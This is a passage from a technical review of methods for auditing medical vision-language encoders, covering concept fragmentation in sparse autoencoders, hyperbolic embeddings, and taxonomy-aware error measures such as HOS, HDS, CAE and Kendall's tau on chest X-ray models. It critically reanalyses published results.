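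An effective number is a count in which minor contributors matter less. Suppose four features carry a concept, with shares $w$ of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A plain count gives 4, although one feature does most of the work. Two common formulas give lower values:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01} \approx 1.92$$

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\right) \approx 2.56$$

If four features each have a share of 0.25, the inverse sum of squares and the exponential entropy are both 4. The two formulas differ most when a concept has a long tail of weak features. If one feature has a share of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the inverse sum of squares is 3.9 and the exponential entropy is 14.1. A CFS of 20 could therefore mean quite different things depending on the formula, so auditors should compare scores only if they come from the same one.

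The same work proposes a training objective called HARP to reduce fragmentation. HARP trains the autoencoder so that the sparse code of a whole study (one examination with its images and report) agrees with the UMLS concepts in the report. The comparison method also uses the ontology, but applies it to each feature separately and measures distances in Euclidean space. On held-out MIMIC-CXR data, the CFS was 76.9 with the comparison method and 22.3 with HARP, a fall of 71 percent, and HARP preserved reconstruction quality.

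HARP trains on concepts from reports, so those concepts should become less scattered, and the results on other collections are more informative. When the features were learned from MIMIC-CXR and then frozen, the CFS was also lower on CheXpert, on NIH ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, and on OpenI, a smaller public collection. Linear probes on the features improved on NIH ChestX-ray14 and OpenI and did about equally well on CheXpert. So the drop in fragmentation is not limited to one hospital, and it did not reduce the information about the labels. But each concept is still spread across 22 features on average.

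### Hyperbolic distance and the source of HARP's gain

The P in HARP stands for Poincaré. The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies inside a ball of radius 1. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used it to embed taxonomies. The distance between two points $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$d(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + 2\,\frac{\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2}{(1 - \|\mathbf{u}\|^2)(1 - \|\mathbf{v}\|^2)}\right)$$

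The denominator shrinks as either point approaches the boundary, so distances there become very large.

This suits trees because a tree needs more and more room as it branches. If the root has four children and every other node has three, the tenth level has 78,732 nodes. In a flat plane, a circle with a radius of 10 has a circumference of about 63, so the nodes would be crowded. In a hyperbolic plane, the circumference grows exponentially with the radius, as the tree does with depth. At a radius of 10, it is about 69,000.

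Hyperbolic distances also behave more like distances in a tree, where the route between two leaves in different main branches runs through the root. If the root is at the centre of the ball and two leaves are each 0.95 from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other, the route through the root has a hyperbolic length of 7.33. The direct route has a length of 6.64, which is 91 percent as long, compared with 71 percent in flat space. General concepts therefore belong near the centre and specific ones near the boundary, and *HCOE* (2026) shows this arrangement for the ICD codes of endocrine diseases.

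Hyperbolic embeddings can have a large advantage over Euclidean ones. Nickel and Kiela embedded the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database, and tested whether each noun's relatives in the WordNet taxonomy ranked among its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a five-dimensional hyperbolic embedding scored 0.823 and a 200-dimensional Euclidean one scored 0.168. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) reached 0.989 with two hyperbolic dimensions and showed how to embed any tree with as little distortion as desired. The guarantee covers trees, but some UMLS vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT, are not strict trees.

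Van Spengler and Mettes (2025) point out in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* that low distortion also requires more numerical precision. A point at hyperbolic distance 20 from the centre is only about 0.000000004 from the boundary in Euclidean distance. Single precision, which is common in neural-network training, would round the point onto the boundary, which is infinitely far from the centre in hyperbolic distance.

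None of this shows that the hyperbolic distance is what reduced fragmentation. HARP differs from its comparison method in the distance it uses and also in whether it applies the ontology to whole studies or to individual features. The abstract covers three of the four combinations:

| Ontology applied to | Euclidean distance | Poincaré distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | CFS 76.9 | Training collapsed, CFS worse |
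| Each study | No result given | CFS 22.3 (HARP) |

With individual features, changing to the Poincaré distance made the results worse. The abstract does not explain the collapse, but it concludes that auditors should evaluate the distance and the level of supervision together. The most important missing result is for study-level training with a Euclidean distance. If that also gave a CFS near 22, the Poincaré distance would have contributed almost nothing.

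The level of supervision plausibly matters because a method that pulls each feature separately towards its place in the ontology doesn't stop fifty features from settling near pleural effusion. A study-level target applies to all the features together, so it could discourage these duplicates.

### Few features per concept, but no separation

A low CFS does not show that an encoder keeps its concepts apart. Suppose a single feature fires for effusion, for pneumothorax and for rib fracture. Each finding then uses exactly one feature, which is the best possible count, even though the feature cannot distinguish any of them. Compare this invented encoder with two others:

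| Invented encoder | Features per concept | Concepts per feature | Separates the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature fires for all three findings | 1 | 3 | No |
| Each finding has one feature of its own | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Each finding has four features of its own | 4 | 1 | Yes |

The first two encoders would have the same CFS, and the third would have the worst. Counting the concepts per feature shows that the first encoder is the bad one. An audit therefore needs both counts and should calculate them on the same images with the same list of concepts.

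HARP's probe results make it unlikely that a single feature represents every finding. A probe could not have separated the findings in that case, but the probes did as well as before or better. Partial merging is harder to rule out. If effusion and atelectasis shared 15 of their 22 features, for example, a probe could still separate them using the other seven. An auditor could check for partial merging by listing each concept's main features and measuring how much the lists overlap.

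Another option is to measure directly how well a feature separates two concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues did this for language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure of how much two distributions differ. For an X-ray encoder, the score would compare a feature's activations on images with effusion and on images with pneumothorax. A feature that fires equally for both would score zero, even if each finding used only a few features.

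### When the score for one concept detects many others

Concept scores from text prompts can overlap in the same way, and the clearest measurement of this comes from pathology. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built a bank of 989 terms for what a pathologist might see under the microscope. They then used PathGen-CLIP-L, a CLIP-type pathology encoder, to score small patches from digital scans of entire tissue sections against those terms.

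The test used 200 terms relevant to the kidney. For each one, it compared 200 patches whose captions mentioned the term, and in which a language model confirmed it was visible, with 200 patches whose captions did not mention it. AUROC measured how well the score of every term in the bank separated the two groups, and any term with an AUROC of at least 0.65 counted as co-predicted.

"Clear cytoplasm" is a typical example. The right terms did best, with AUROCs above 0.88. "Clear cell", which describes much the same appearance, also did well. But so did "clear nucleus", which refers to a different part of the cell, and "corp rond", an abnormal skin cell that would not be expected in a kidney. In PathGen-CLIP-L, the text vectors for "clear nucleus" and "corp rond" are nearly identical, so their scores will be nearly the same on any image.

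On average across the 200 concepts, the best matching term had an AUROC of 0.731, and 83.0 terms in the bank passed the threshold. For 63 concepts, more than 100 terms passed. Sampling noise cannot explain why so many terms passed. With 200 patches in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative score would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.65 would be five standard errors away.

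But some of these terms may be correct. Clear cytoplasm is typical of clear-cell kidney cancer, which also has a characteristic network of fine blood vessels. If most of the positive patches come from this cancer and most of the negative ones do not, a score that identified the vessels perfectly would also pass the threshold. Lazard and colleagues think most of the co-predicted terms are probably errors because there are so many. Drawing both groups of patches from the same type of tumour would show how many terms are still co-predicted.

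Lazard and colleagues addressed the overlap with SpLiCE. Like a sparse autoencoder, SpLiCE rebuilds an image vector from a few directions, but it uses the text vectors of the bank's terms as those directions. This reduces overlap because once "clear cytoplasm" accounts for part of the image vector, less remains for "clear nucleus" to account for. With about 25 active terms per image, the average number of co-predicted terms fell from 83.0 to 1.9.

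The AUROC of the right term also fell, from 0.731 to 0.582, which is below the threshold of 0.65, so the right term often failed the test too. Part of the improvement therefore comes from so many activations being zero. Even a term that SpLiCE never activates on the negative patches must be active on at least 30 percent of the positive ones to reach 0.65. Few terms are, because only 25 of the 989 can be active on each patch. The fall to 1.9 therefore overstates how much better the method distinguishes concepts.

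Still, the trade was worthwhile for Lazard and colleagues, who wanted to explain in words what a classifier had learned about a type of tumour. They compared the explanations with descriptions curated by pathologists, using an F1 score assigned by a language model. Random terms had an F1 of 0.09 and ordinary similarity scores had an F1 of 0.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping only the 25 highest similarity scores for each patch raised F1 to 0.31, and SpLiCE raised it to 0.47.

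Lazard and colleagues ran a simulation that suggests why overlap does so much damage. They generated artificial scores in which one concept truly distinguished two classes, with an AUROC of 0.75, and added spurious concepts with AUROCs of around 0.7. With 15 or more spurious concepts among the 989, the explanation usually failed to rank the true concept first. The real encoder often produced more than 50 co-predicted terms for concepts that it detected about this well.

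These numbers come from one pathology encoder and can't be assumed to hold for chest X-rays. But CLEAR also relies on similarity scores, and its bank of observations is hundreds of times larger, many of them with similar meanings. The same test would be easy to run on CLEAR with labelled images.

### Findings that come in degrees

Having many features for one concept may not be a defect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are manifolds in a model's vector space, curved shapes along which a quantity changes gradually, rather than single directions. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and temperatures and years also form smooth shapes. These shapes affect the model's behaviour, since moving a vector gradually from the region for Wednesday to the region for Thursday gradually changed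 the words the model predicted.

Many radiological findings also vary in degree. A pleural effusion can be a trace of fluid or fill half the chest, and a heart can be slightly or greatly enlarged. If an encoder represents effusion as a curve from small to large, a single direction cannot follow it, so the autoencoder has to use several features.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the ways in which it can do so. In the best case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features $S$ reconstructs every point $\mathbf{x}$ on the manifold to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

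$$\left\| \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i \right\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The group needs at most one feature per dimension of the flat space containing the manifold, so two would be enough for a curve that lies in a plane. In shattering, each feature is active only on its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve.

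They tested this first on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four features for each data point. With fewer it shattered the shapes, and with more it diluted them. They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's vectors. These needed considerably more features to reconstruct a manifold than it has dimensions, so they were mostly in the diluted regime. When the vectors represented calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

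The ideal CFS is therefore not necessarily 1. Five sizes of effusion, on either side of the chest, with free or loculated fluid, already make twenty combinations that a radiologist might want to distinguish. An encoder with a feature for each would have a high CFS and might be more useful than one with a single effusion feature. But Bhalla and colleagues' own results suggest that much of the spread in current autoencoders is redundant, so a high CFS does not necessarily reflect useful distinctions.

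An auditor could separate shattering from dilution, at least in clear cases, by reporting the effective number calculated both image by image and from the activations of all effusion images together. Suppose ten features each cover a tenth of the range of effusion sizes, and each image activates only the feature that matches its effusion size. The effective number is 1 for each image and 10 for all the images together. If the ten features are instead redundant and equally active on every effusion image, it is 10 both times.

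HARP may have reduced CFS by removing redundant features or by merging features for small and large effusions. Probes trained on labels that record only whether a finding is present would not detect such a merger. The preserved reconstruction is some evidence against it, but effusion size may account for so little of the variation in the embeddings that losing it would hardly affect the reconstruction error. Predicting radiologists' grades of effusion size from the features before and after HARP would be a more direct test.

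Bhalla and colleagues propose interpreting features in groups, which would turn the CFS into a count of groups. To find the groups, they fit an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. On three known manifolds, the model recovered the right groups, and so did a simpler measure of how often features are active together, but comparing the features' directions did not.

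This method would face a difficulty in medicine that it does not face with days and colours. Effusion and atelectasis often occur in the same patient, so their features will often be active together. Features for small and large effusions rarely will be, even though they belong to the same finding. The Ising model can use both kinds of relation to form groups, but it cannot distinguish pairs that reflect a single finding from pairs that reflect two diseases that tend to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues regard this kind of grouping as an unreliable workaround until better autoencoders exist, and all their evidence comes from artificial data and a language model. An auditor cannot yet assume that effusion size forms a smooth curve in MedCLIP or MedSigLIP, but could look for one by plotting the image vectors of effusions that radiologists have graded by size.

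## Do a model's errors and embeddings follow the medical hierarchy?

An encoder could have one clean feature for every finding and still relate the findings in ways no radiologist would. Auditors can check this by measuring how far a model's wrong labels are from the correct ones in the medical taxonomy, and whether its embeddings follow the taxonomy's order of general and specific terms. Schaper and colleagues measured both on PadChest-GR and concluded that better alignment with the taxonomy leads to fewer severe errors, but their results only partly support this.

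### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary F1 treats all wrong labels alike. If an X-ray shows a fracture and the model's only label is osteopenia (low bone density), the model gets an F1 of 0, the same score it would get for answering "nodule".

The Hierarchical Overlap Score (HOS) gives credit for the part of the tree that two labels share. The auditor extends the true label set $Y$ and the predicted set $\hat{Y}$ with all the ancestors of their labels and then calculates precision, recall and F1 on the extended sets:

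$$P = \frac{|\hat{Y}_{aug} \cap Y_{aug}|}{|\hat{Y}_{aug}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\hat{Y}_{aug} \cap Y_{aug}|}{|Y_{aug}|}, \qquad \text{HOS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Fracture and osteopenia have the same two ancestors, "skeletal abnormalities" and "thoracic structural abnormalities". Each extended set has three nodes, two of which match, so precision, recall and HOS are all 0.67. A nodule is in a different main branch and shares no ancestor with a fracture, so that answer still scores 0. These figures leave out the root of the tree. Counting it as a shared ancestor would raise the score for osteopenia to 0.75 and the score for nodule above 0.

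Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, point out that adding all ancestors penalises errors too heavily at nodes with many ancestors. Suppose the model labels the fracture correctly but adds "signs of air trapping", which is four levels down in another branch. This wrong label brings three wrong ancestors with it, and HOS falls to 0.60. Adding only the general label "Pulmonary and Pleural Diseases" instead would give an HOS of 0.86. Kosmopoulos and colleagues propose adding ancestors only up to the lowest one that the true and predicted labels share. Predicting osteopenia for fracture then scores 0.5, as does confusing any other two siblings, whatever their depth.

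The Hierarchical Distance Score (HDS) is an F1 score that gives a wrong label partial credit, which shrinks with the number of steps between it and the true label on the shortest path through the tree. Fracture is two steps from osteopenia, up to "skeletal abnormalities" and down again. It is at least five steps from nodule, because the path goes up three steps to the root and then down at least two. In Schaper and colleagues' illustrations, a prediction with several false labels in the right branch keeps a fairly high HOS but loses more on HDS.

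### Errors in the wrong branch

Schaper and colleagues also introduce a measure for the worst mistakes, the Catastrophic Abstraction Error (CAE). Let $B(Y)$ be the set of main branches that contain at least one label from $Y$. A prediction is a CAE if

$$B(Y) \cap B(\hat{Y}) = \emptyset$$

A prediction is a CAE when none of the predicted labels is in the same main branch of the hierarchy as any of the true ones. For a fracture, "nodule" is a CAE but "osteopenia" is not.

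An error is not a CAE if at least one predicted label is in the same branch as a true finding. If an X-ray shows a fracture and a pleural effusion and the model predicts only "nodule", it misses both findings and adds a false one. This is not a CAE, because effusion and nodule are both in the pulmonary and pleural branch. Patients with findings in several branches therefore produce few CAEs, and a model that assigned every label to every image would produce none.

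### General and specific terms

Kendall's tau is a measure of the embeddings, and Schaper and colleagues took it from Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*. Alper and Averbuch-Elor observed that encoders like CLIP tend to place general descriptions more centrally than specific ones. As the centre $\mathbf{r}$ they used the vector of an empty text, since an empty caption could accompany any image. The measure of how specific a term with vector $\mathbf{e}$ is, according to the encoder, is its distance from this point:

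$$d_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{e}) = \|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{r}\|$$

For vectors of length 1, this distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{r})}$. A term therefore counts as specific if its vector is unlike the vector of an empty caption.

For a path with $n$ nodes, the auditor checks every pair of terms. If $C$ pairs are in the right order, with the more general term closer to the centre, and $D$ pairs are in the wrong order, then without ties

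$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The path from "Pulmonary and Pleural Diseases" to "signs of air trapping" has four nodes, which form six pairs. If an encoder swapped only the last two terms, five of the six pairs would still be in the right order, giving a tau of 0.67.

Scores for single paths are noisy. If an encoder put the four terms in random order, tau would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.49, which is about the spread across paths seen in the five encoders' scores. Averaging over many paths reduces this noise, but the paths share their more general terms, so one misplaced general term can lower the scores of a whole branch.

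Alper and Averbuch-Elor calculated tau from text vectors alone, without images. On 1,000 hand-checked sets of everyday captions, a base-size CLIP model had a tau of 0.89, compared with 0.25 for base CLIP on the radiology tree. CLIP presumably knows less about radiology, but text length may also matter. The everyday captions grow longer as they become more specific, for example from "animal" and "goat" to a full sentence about a goat eating leaves. The radiology path starts with a four-word term, "Pulmonary and Pleural Diseases", and later reaches a two-word term, "Hyperinflated lung". If longer texts are farther from the empty text, the everyday captions have an advantage unrelated to meaning. Repeating the measurement with terms of equal length would show how large that advantage is.

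### The five encoders

Schaper and colleagues first set each encoder's threshold to the value that maximised its F1 on validation images. The table lists the test results in order of F1, and all values except tau are percentages.

| Encoder | F1 | HDS | HOS | CAE | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 22.4 | 21.5 | 43.2 | 19.5 | −0.17 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15.4 | 8.7 | 40.3 | 11.6 | −0.69 |
| MedCLIP | 14.0 | 0.03 | 24.5 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
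| CLIP | 11.5 | 3.4 | 33.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| PubMedCLIP | 9.7 | 2.5 | 37.6 | 1.5 | 0.72 |

MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP have the highest F1 and the highest scores on both hierarchical measures, but also by far the most catastrophic errors. They are the only encoders with a negative tau, which means they tend to place specific terms closer to the centre than general ones. MedSigLIP follows the taxonomy best by HOS and HDS, but MedCLIP does by CAE and PubMedCLIP by tau.

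MedCLIP has a CAE rate of only 0.2 percent, but its HDS is almost zero. A model that returns far too many labels would have this combination of scores. In the extreme case, a model that returned all 117 nodes for an X-ray with a single fracture would get three nodes right, giving it an HOS of 0.05 and no CAE. MedCLIP's HOS is well above that but is still the lowest of the five. The average number of labels per image would show whether overprediction explains MedCLIP's low CAE rate, and auditors should always report it alongside CAE.

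The same effect may make accurate encoders look dangerous. An encoder that returns one label per image makes a CAE whenever that label is in the wrong main branch, while an encoder that returns ten makes a CAE only if all ten are. Some of the difference between MedSigLIP's 19.5 percent and CLIP's 0.5 percent may therefore come from the number of labels each returns.

### Thresholds that limit catastrophic errors

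Schaper and colleagues tried to reduce CAEs without retraining by choosing the threshold $\delta$ differently:

$$\delta_{\text{safety}} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; F_1(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CAE}(\delta) \le 1\%$$

They explain that a lower threshold lets more labels through, so at least one is more likely to be in the right branch. The method therefore reduces CAEs by adding labels.

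For MedSigLIP, it cut CAE from 19.5 to 0.9 percent, but F1 also fell, from 22.4 to 17.9 percent. HOS fell from 43.2 to 31.7 percent and HDS from 21.5 to 8.2 percent, so by both measures the labels matched the taxonomy less well. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how doctors use the labels. An extra label could prompt a radiologist to look at the right region, which CAE measures, but it could also lead to an unnecessary CT scan, which CAE does not measure.

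The 1 percent limit on the CAE rate applied to the validation images and often did not hold on the test images, where the rate was 2.4 percent for BiomedCLIP, 2.2 percent for PubMedCLIP and 1.5 percent for CLIP. CLIP, PubMedCLIP and MedCLIP all made more catastrophic errors with the new threshold than the old one. The test set has only about 900 images, so if the rate is the share of images with a CAE, 1 percent is about nine images. A hospital that wanted to guarantee a limit would need a much larger validation set, or a stricter limit to leave a margin.

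### Fine-tuning on the taxonomy

Schaper and colleagues also retrained parts of CLIP in two ways. The first, SigLIP fine-tuning, adapts CLIP to the hospital's images without using the hierarchy. It applies SigLIP's pairwise loss to images and sentences from PadChest-GR and updates only the final projection layers, which map each encoder's output into the shared space.

Radial embedding fine-tuning adds the hierarchy. It uses a loss from Alper and Averbuch-Elor, who define the exterior angle $\Xi$ between a general term $\mathbf{e}$ and another term $\mathbf{e}'$ as the angle between the line from the centre to $\mathbf{e}$ and the line from $\mathbf{e}$ to $\mathbf{e}'$:

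$$\Xi_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}') = \arccos \frac{(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{r})^\top(\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})}{\|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{r}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}\|}$$

The angle is zero if $\mathbf{e}'$ lies straight beyond $\mathbf{e}$ as seen from the centre. For a term $\mathbf{e}'$ that belongs under $\mathbf{e}$ and a term $\mathbf{e}''$ that does not, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{RE} = \Xi_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}') - \Xi_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}'')$$

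For example, if $\mathbf{e}$ is "Pulmonary and Pleural Diseases", $\mathbf{e}'$ could be "Pulmonary Patterns" and $\mathbf{e}''$ could be "Thoracic Structural Abnormalities". Training pulls $\mathbf{e}'$ behind its parent $\mathbf{e}$ and pushes $\mathbf{e}''$ away from that line. Schaper and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen in this step, so the loss rearranges the text vectors.

They tested each method alone and both together. "Capped" columns use the threshold with the 1 percent limit, and all figures are percentages.

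| Fine-tuning of CLIP | F1 | HOS | CAE | F1, capped | HOS, capped | CAE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 33.3 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 34.6 | 1.5 |
| Radial only | 10.8 | 30.7 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 31.1 | 1.8 |
| SigLIP only | 24.4 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 17.3 | 30.3 | 3.5 |
| SigLIP and radial | 21.8 | 37.3 | 6.4 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 1.6 |

SigLIP fine-tuning alone more than doubled F1 but raised CAE to 35.6 percent. Adding radial embeddings cut CAE to 6.4 percent and lowered F1 by only 2.6 points. This is the most striking result in favour of using the taxonomy.

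A larger number of labels could also explain part of that drop. HOS fell slightly, from 39.0 to 37.3 percent, and HDS fell from 19.6 to 18.0 percent. HOS should have risen if radial embeddings had only moved wrong labels from the wrong branch to the right one. Additional labels would lower all three figures, as they did for MedSigLIP.

The capped results are more convincing. With the cap, radial embeddings raised F1 from 17.3 to 21.2 percent and HDS from 5.7 to 15.0 percent, and lowered CAE from 3.5 to 1.6 percent. Adding labels usually improves CAE at the expense of the other scores, so it is unlikely to explain an improvement in all of them. Radial embeddings seem to have given the adapted CLIP a better trade-off between accuracy and catastrophic errors, but they did not help the unadapted CLIP. The final model has about the same HOS as plain CLIP under the same cap, so its large gain in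 F1 did not bring a closer match by that measure.

### Does better alignment mean fewer severe errors?

Fine-tuning with both methods raised CLIP's tau from 0.25 to 0.86, and Schaper and colleagues suggest that better taxonomy alignment lowers CAE rates. At first sight, the five untuned encoders fit this pattern, because the two with negative tau have the most CAEs.

However, the ranking by tau has a rank correlation of only 0.5 with the ranking by low CAE, and this drops to 0.1 with the capped thresholds. Ranking the encoders by low F1 predicts low CAE slightly better than tau does, with a correlation of 0.6. With only five encoders, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant. But the data fit another explanation at least as well: the more accurate encoders had more CAEs, perhaps because they returned fewer labels, and they also happened to have negative tau.

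The fine-tuned model is no better evidence for a general link. Its tau is much higher than plain CLIP's, but so is its CAE rate at the threshold for the best F1 (6.4 percent compared with 0.5 percent). With the limit, the two rates are nearly equal. The improvement appears only against the model fine-tuned with SigLIP alone, and Schaper and colleagues give no tau for that model.

Geometry also gives a reason to doubt the link. Tau depends only on how far each term is from the centre, whereas a cross-branch error depends on which prompts an image vector is closest to. An encoder could place the terms of each level of the tree at the right distance but put fracture right next to nodule. Its tau would be 1, but it would often confuse the two. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related conflict in hyperbolic encoders, where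 matching an image with its text favours similar distances from the centre, while placing specific concepts below general ones requires different distances. The training method it proposes, AURORA, uses separate objectives, so that direction encodes the match in meaning and distance encodes the order from general to specific. An audit could likewise report tau together with a measure of direction, such as whether terms from the same branch are closer to each other than to terms from other branches.

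The tau of 0.86 is also partly a training score. Schaper and colleagues built training examples from the root-to-leaf path of each finding and then measured tau on the paths of the same tree, so the model had already been trained on the order of the terms, even though the test images were new. Measuring tau on branches left out of training would show whether the model had learned a general order or memorised this one.

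According to *A Hierarchy-Aware Video-Language Model Evaluation and Hyperbolic Baseline for Surgery* (2026), existing hierarchy-aware losses and reranking methods make errors more severe on medical hierarchies. These methods were designed for trees in which only the leaves are labels, but every node in a medical hierarchy is a valid diagnosis. In PadChest-GR, too, some labels are parents of other labels. "Hyperinflated lung" is both a finding and the parent of "signs of air trapping", so a model that always moves towards the leaves would often be too specific.

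### Uncertainty before the final label

A model's top label doesn't show how probable the other labels were. A model that gives fracture 51 percent and osteopenia 49 percent returns the same top label as one that gives fracture 51 percent and nodule 49 percent. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's probabilities with a human hierarchy.

They give each concept the probability the model assigned to it and then add up the probabilities from the bottom of the hierarchy, so that each parent gets the sum of its children. Abstraction match is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when one moves from a lower level $l_h$ to a higher level $l_g$, averaged over the images in a dataset $D$:

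$$M(l_g, l_h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i} \left[ H(V_{i,h}) - H(V_{i,g}) \right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, and $V_{i,h}$ contains the probabilities of all concepts at level $l_h$ for image $i$.

Suppose a model splits its probability 60/20/20 over three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three classes have the same parent, the parent gets 100 percent and the entropy falls to zero, so the abstraction match is 1.37 bits. If they have three different parents, the split is still 60/20/20 one level up and the match is zero. Boggust and colleagues show three photographs with roughly this split. In one, the model divided its probability among species of tree. In another, it divided its probability among classes from three unrelated groups, including large plant-eating or omnivorous animals and fruit and vegetables.

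The third photograph shows why a low match may not mean the model is wrong. The candidates were shark, whale and dolphin, which the hierarchy divides into fish and aquatic mammals. If shark had the 60 percent, moving up a level would remove only 0.40 of the 1.37 bits, although the three animals look alike. ICD-10 similarly divides pleural effusions by cause.

The photographs come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and the model was a small image classifier with 67.7 percent accuracy. For images of people, the parent concept removed 74 percent of the uncertainty. An auditor needs a baseline to judge such a figure, because even a model that had learned nothing would show some reduction. If it gave all 100 classes equal probability, its entropy would be 6.64 bits at the class level and 4.32 bits at the group level, a drop of 35 percent. Scoring the same outputs against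 a shuffled hierarchy would give a baseline for any model.

Boggust and colleagues also found that the model settled on a single class or a single group in nearly half of its decisions, but these decisions accounted for only 18 percent of its mistakes. About half of the mistakes came from images for which its predictions spanned at least four unrelated concepts. Most errors therefore involved more than confusion between classes in the same group.

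Concept co-confusion identifies which concepts the model mixes up. For concepts $k$ and $l$ with probabilities $v_{ik}$ and $v_{il}$ on image $i$, it is

$$C(k, l) = \frac{\sum_i H([v_{ik}, v_{il}])}{\sum_i H([0.5, 0.5])}$$

On a single image, a pair with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47. An auditor can list the pairs with the highest scores and look for those that are far apart in the hierarchy. In a language model that predicted people's professions, one such pair was lawyer and painter.

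As written, however, the formula gives high scores to some pairs that the model does not confuse. If fracture has a probability of 0.6 and scoliosis has 0, the score is 0.44, almost as high as the score for 0.9 and 0.1. A concept about which the model is often unsure would therefore score higher with every other concept. Multiplying the two probabilities would avoid this, because the product is zero when either probability is zero.

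Both measures were designed for models whose probabilities add up to 1, but a chest X-ray can show several findings at once. If it shows a fracture and an effusion, a model should give both high scores, even though they are in different branches of the hierarchy. An auditor would have to start with images that show a single finding and convert the similarity scores into probabilities over the candidate labels. An auditor can also apply the method to a dataset's labels, as Boggust and colleagues did when they asked clinical coding experts to audit MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records.

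### Extracting a tree from the embeddings

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extract a hierarchy from the encoder and then compare it with human ontologies. They average the vectors of each class, then repeatedly merge the two most similar classes into a parent until a single tree remains. Each parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, scaled to length 1. Each parent is named after the closest entry in WordNet, with no name used twice.

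To score the tree, they match each parent $u$ to a concept $\rho(u)$ in the ontology, namely the lowest common ancestor of all the classes below it. For each parent $u$ and child $v$, they then find the number of steps $\delta$ from $\rho(u)$ down to $\rho(v)$:

$$S_{\text{edge}}(u \to v) = \begin{cases} \min(1,\, 2/\delta) & \text{if there is a path} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One or two steps get the full score, and four steps get half. The average over all parent-child pairs is the tree's consistency score.

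This definition seems too lenient. Every class below a child is also below its parent, so if the ontology is a tree, the parent's lowest common ancestor can never be below the child's. A path therefore always exists, and even an absurd grouping loses points only if many steps separate its members from their common ancestor. In Schwalbe and colleagues' example, a link from "canine" to "equine" scores zero, which suggests that their software may have used the names instead. An auditor who adopts the score should first calculate it for random trees.

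Schwalbe and colleagues applied the method to 13 vision-language models and four collections of everyday images, including one of 200 bird species. They compared trees built from image vectors with trees built from text vectors. Text trees matched human ontologies only slightly better, by a statistically significant 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.032. Classification was much more accurate with image vectors, averaging 74 percent compared with 52 percent for text. Across models and datasets, higher accuracy was associated with lower consistency, with correlations of about −0.45, −0.21 and −0.29 for three ontologies.

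Schaper and colleagues' most accurate encoders also had the worst tau. The results for everyday images and chest X-rays thus agree, although tau and the consistency score measure different things. A possible reason is that classification rewards an encoder for separating similar classes, while a taxonomy groups them. The difference between text and images also matters when interpreting tau. A text encoder may have learned from language that a fracture is a kind of skeletal abnormality, but this does not show that the image encoder groups the corresponding X-rays the same way.

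The extracted trees were less reliable with more classes. Schwalbe and colleagues classified images by following each tree from the root to a leaf and compared the accuracy with that of ordinary classification. The trees retained 94 percent of the accuracy for ten classes, 55 percent for 100 and 26 percent for 1,000. PadChest-GR's tree has 117 nodes, so a tree extracted from a chest X-ray encoder might describe the encoder's behaviour only roughly.

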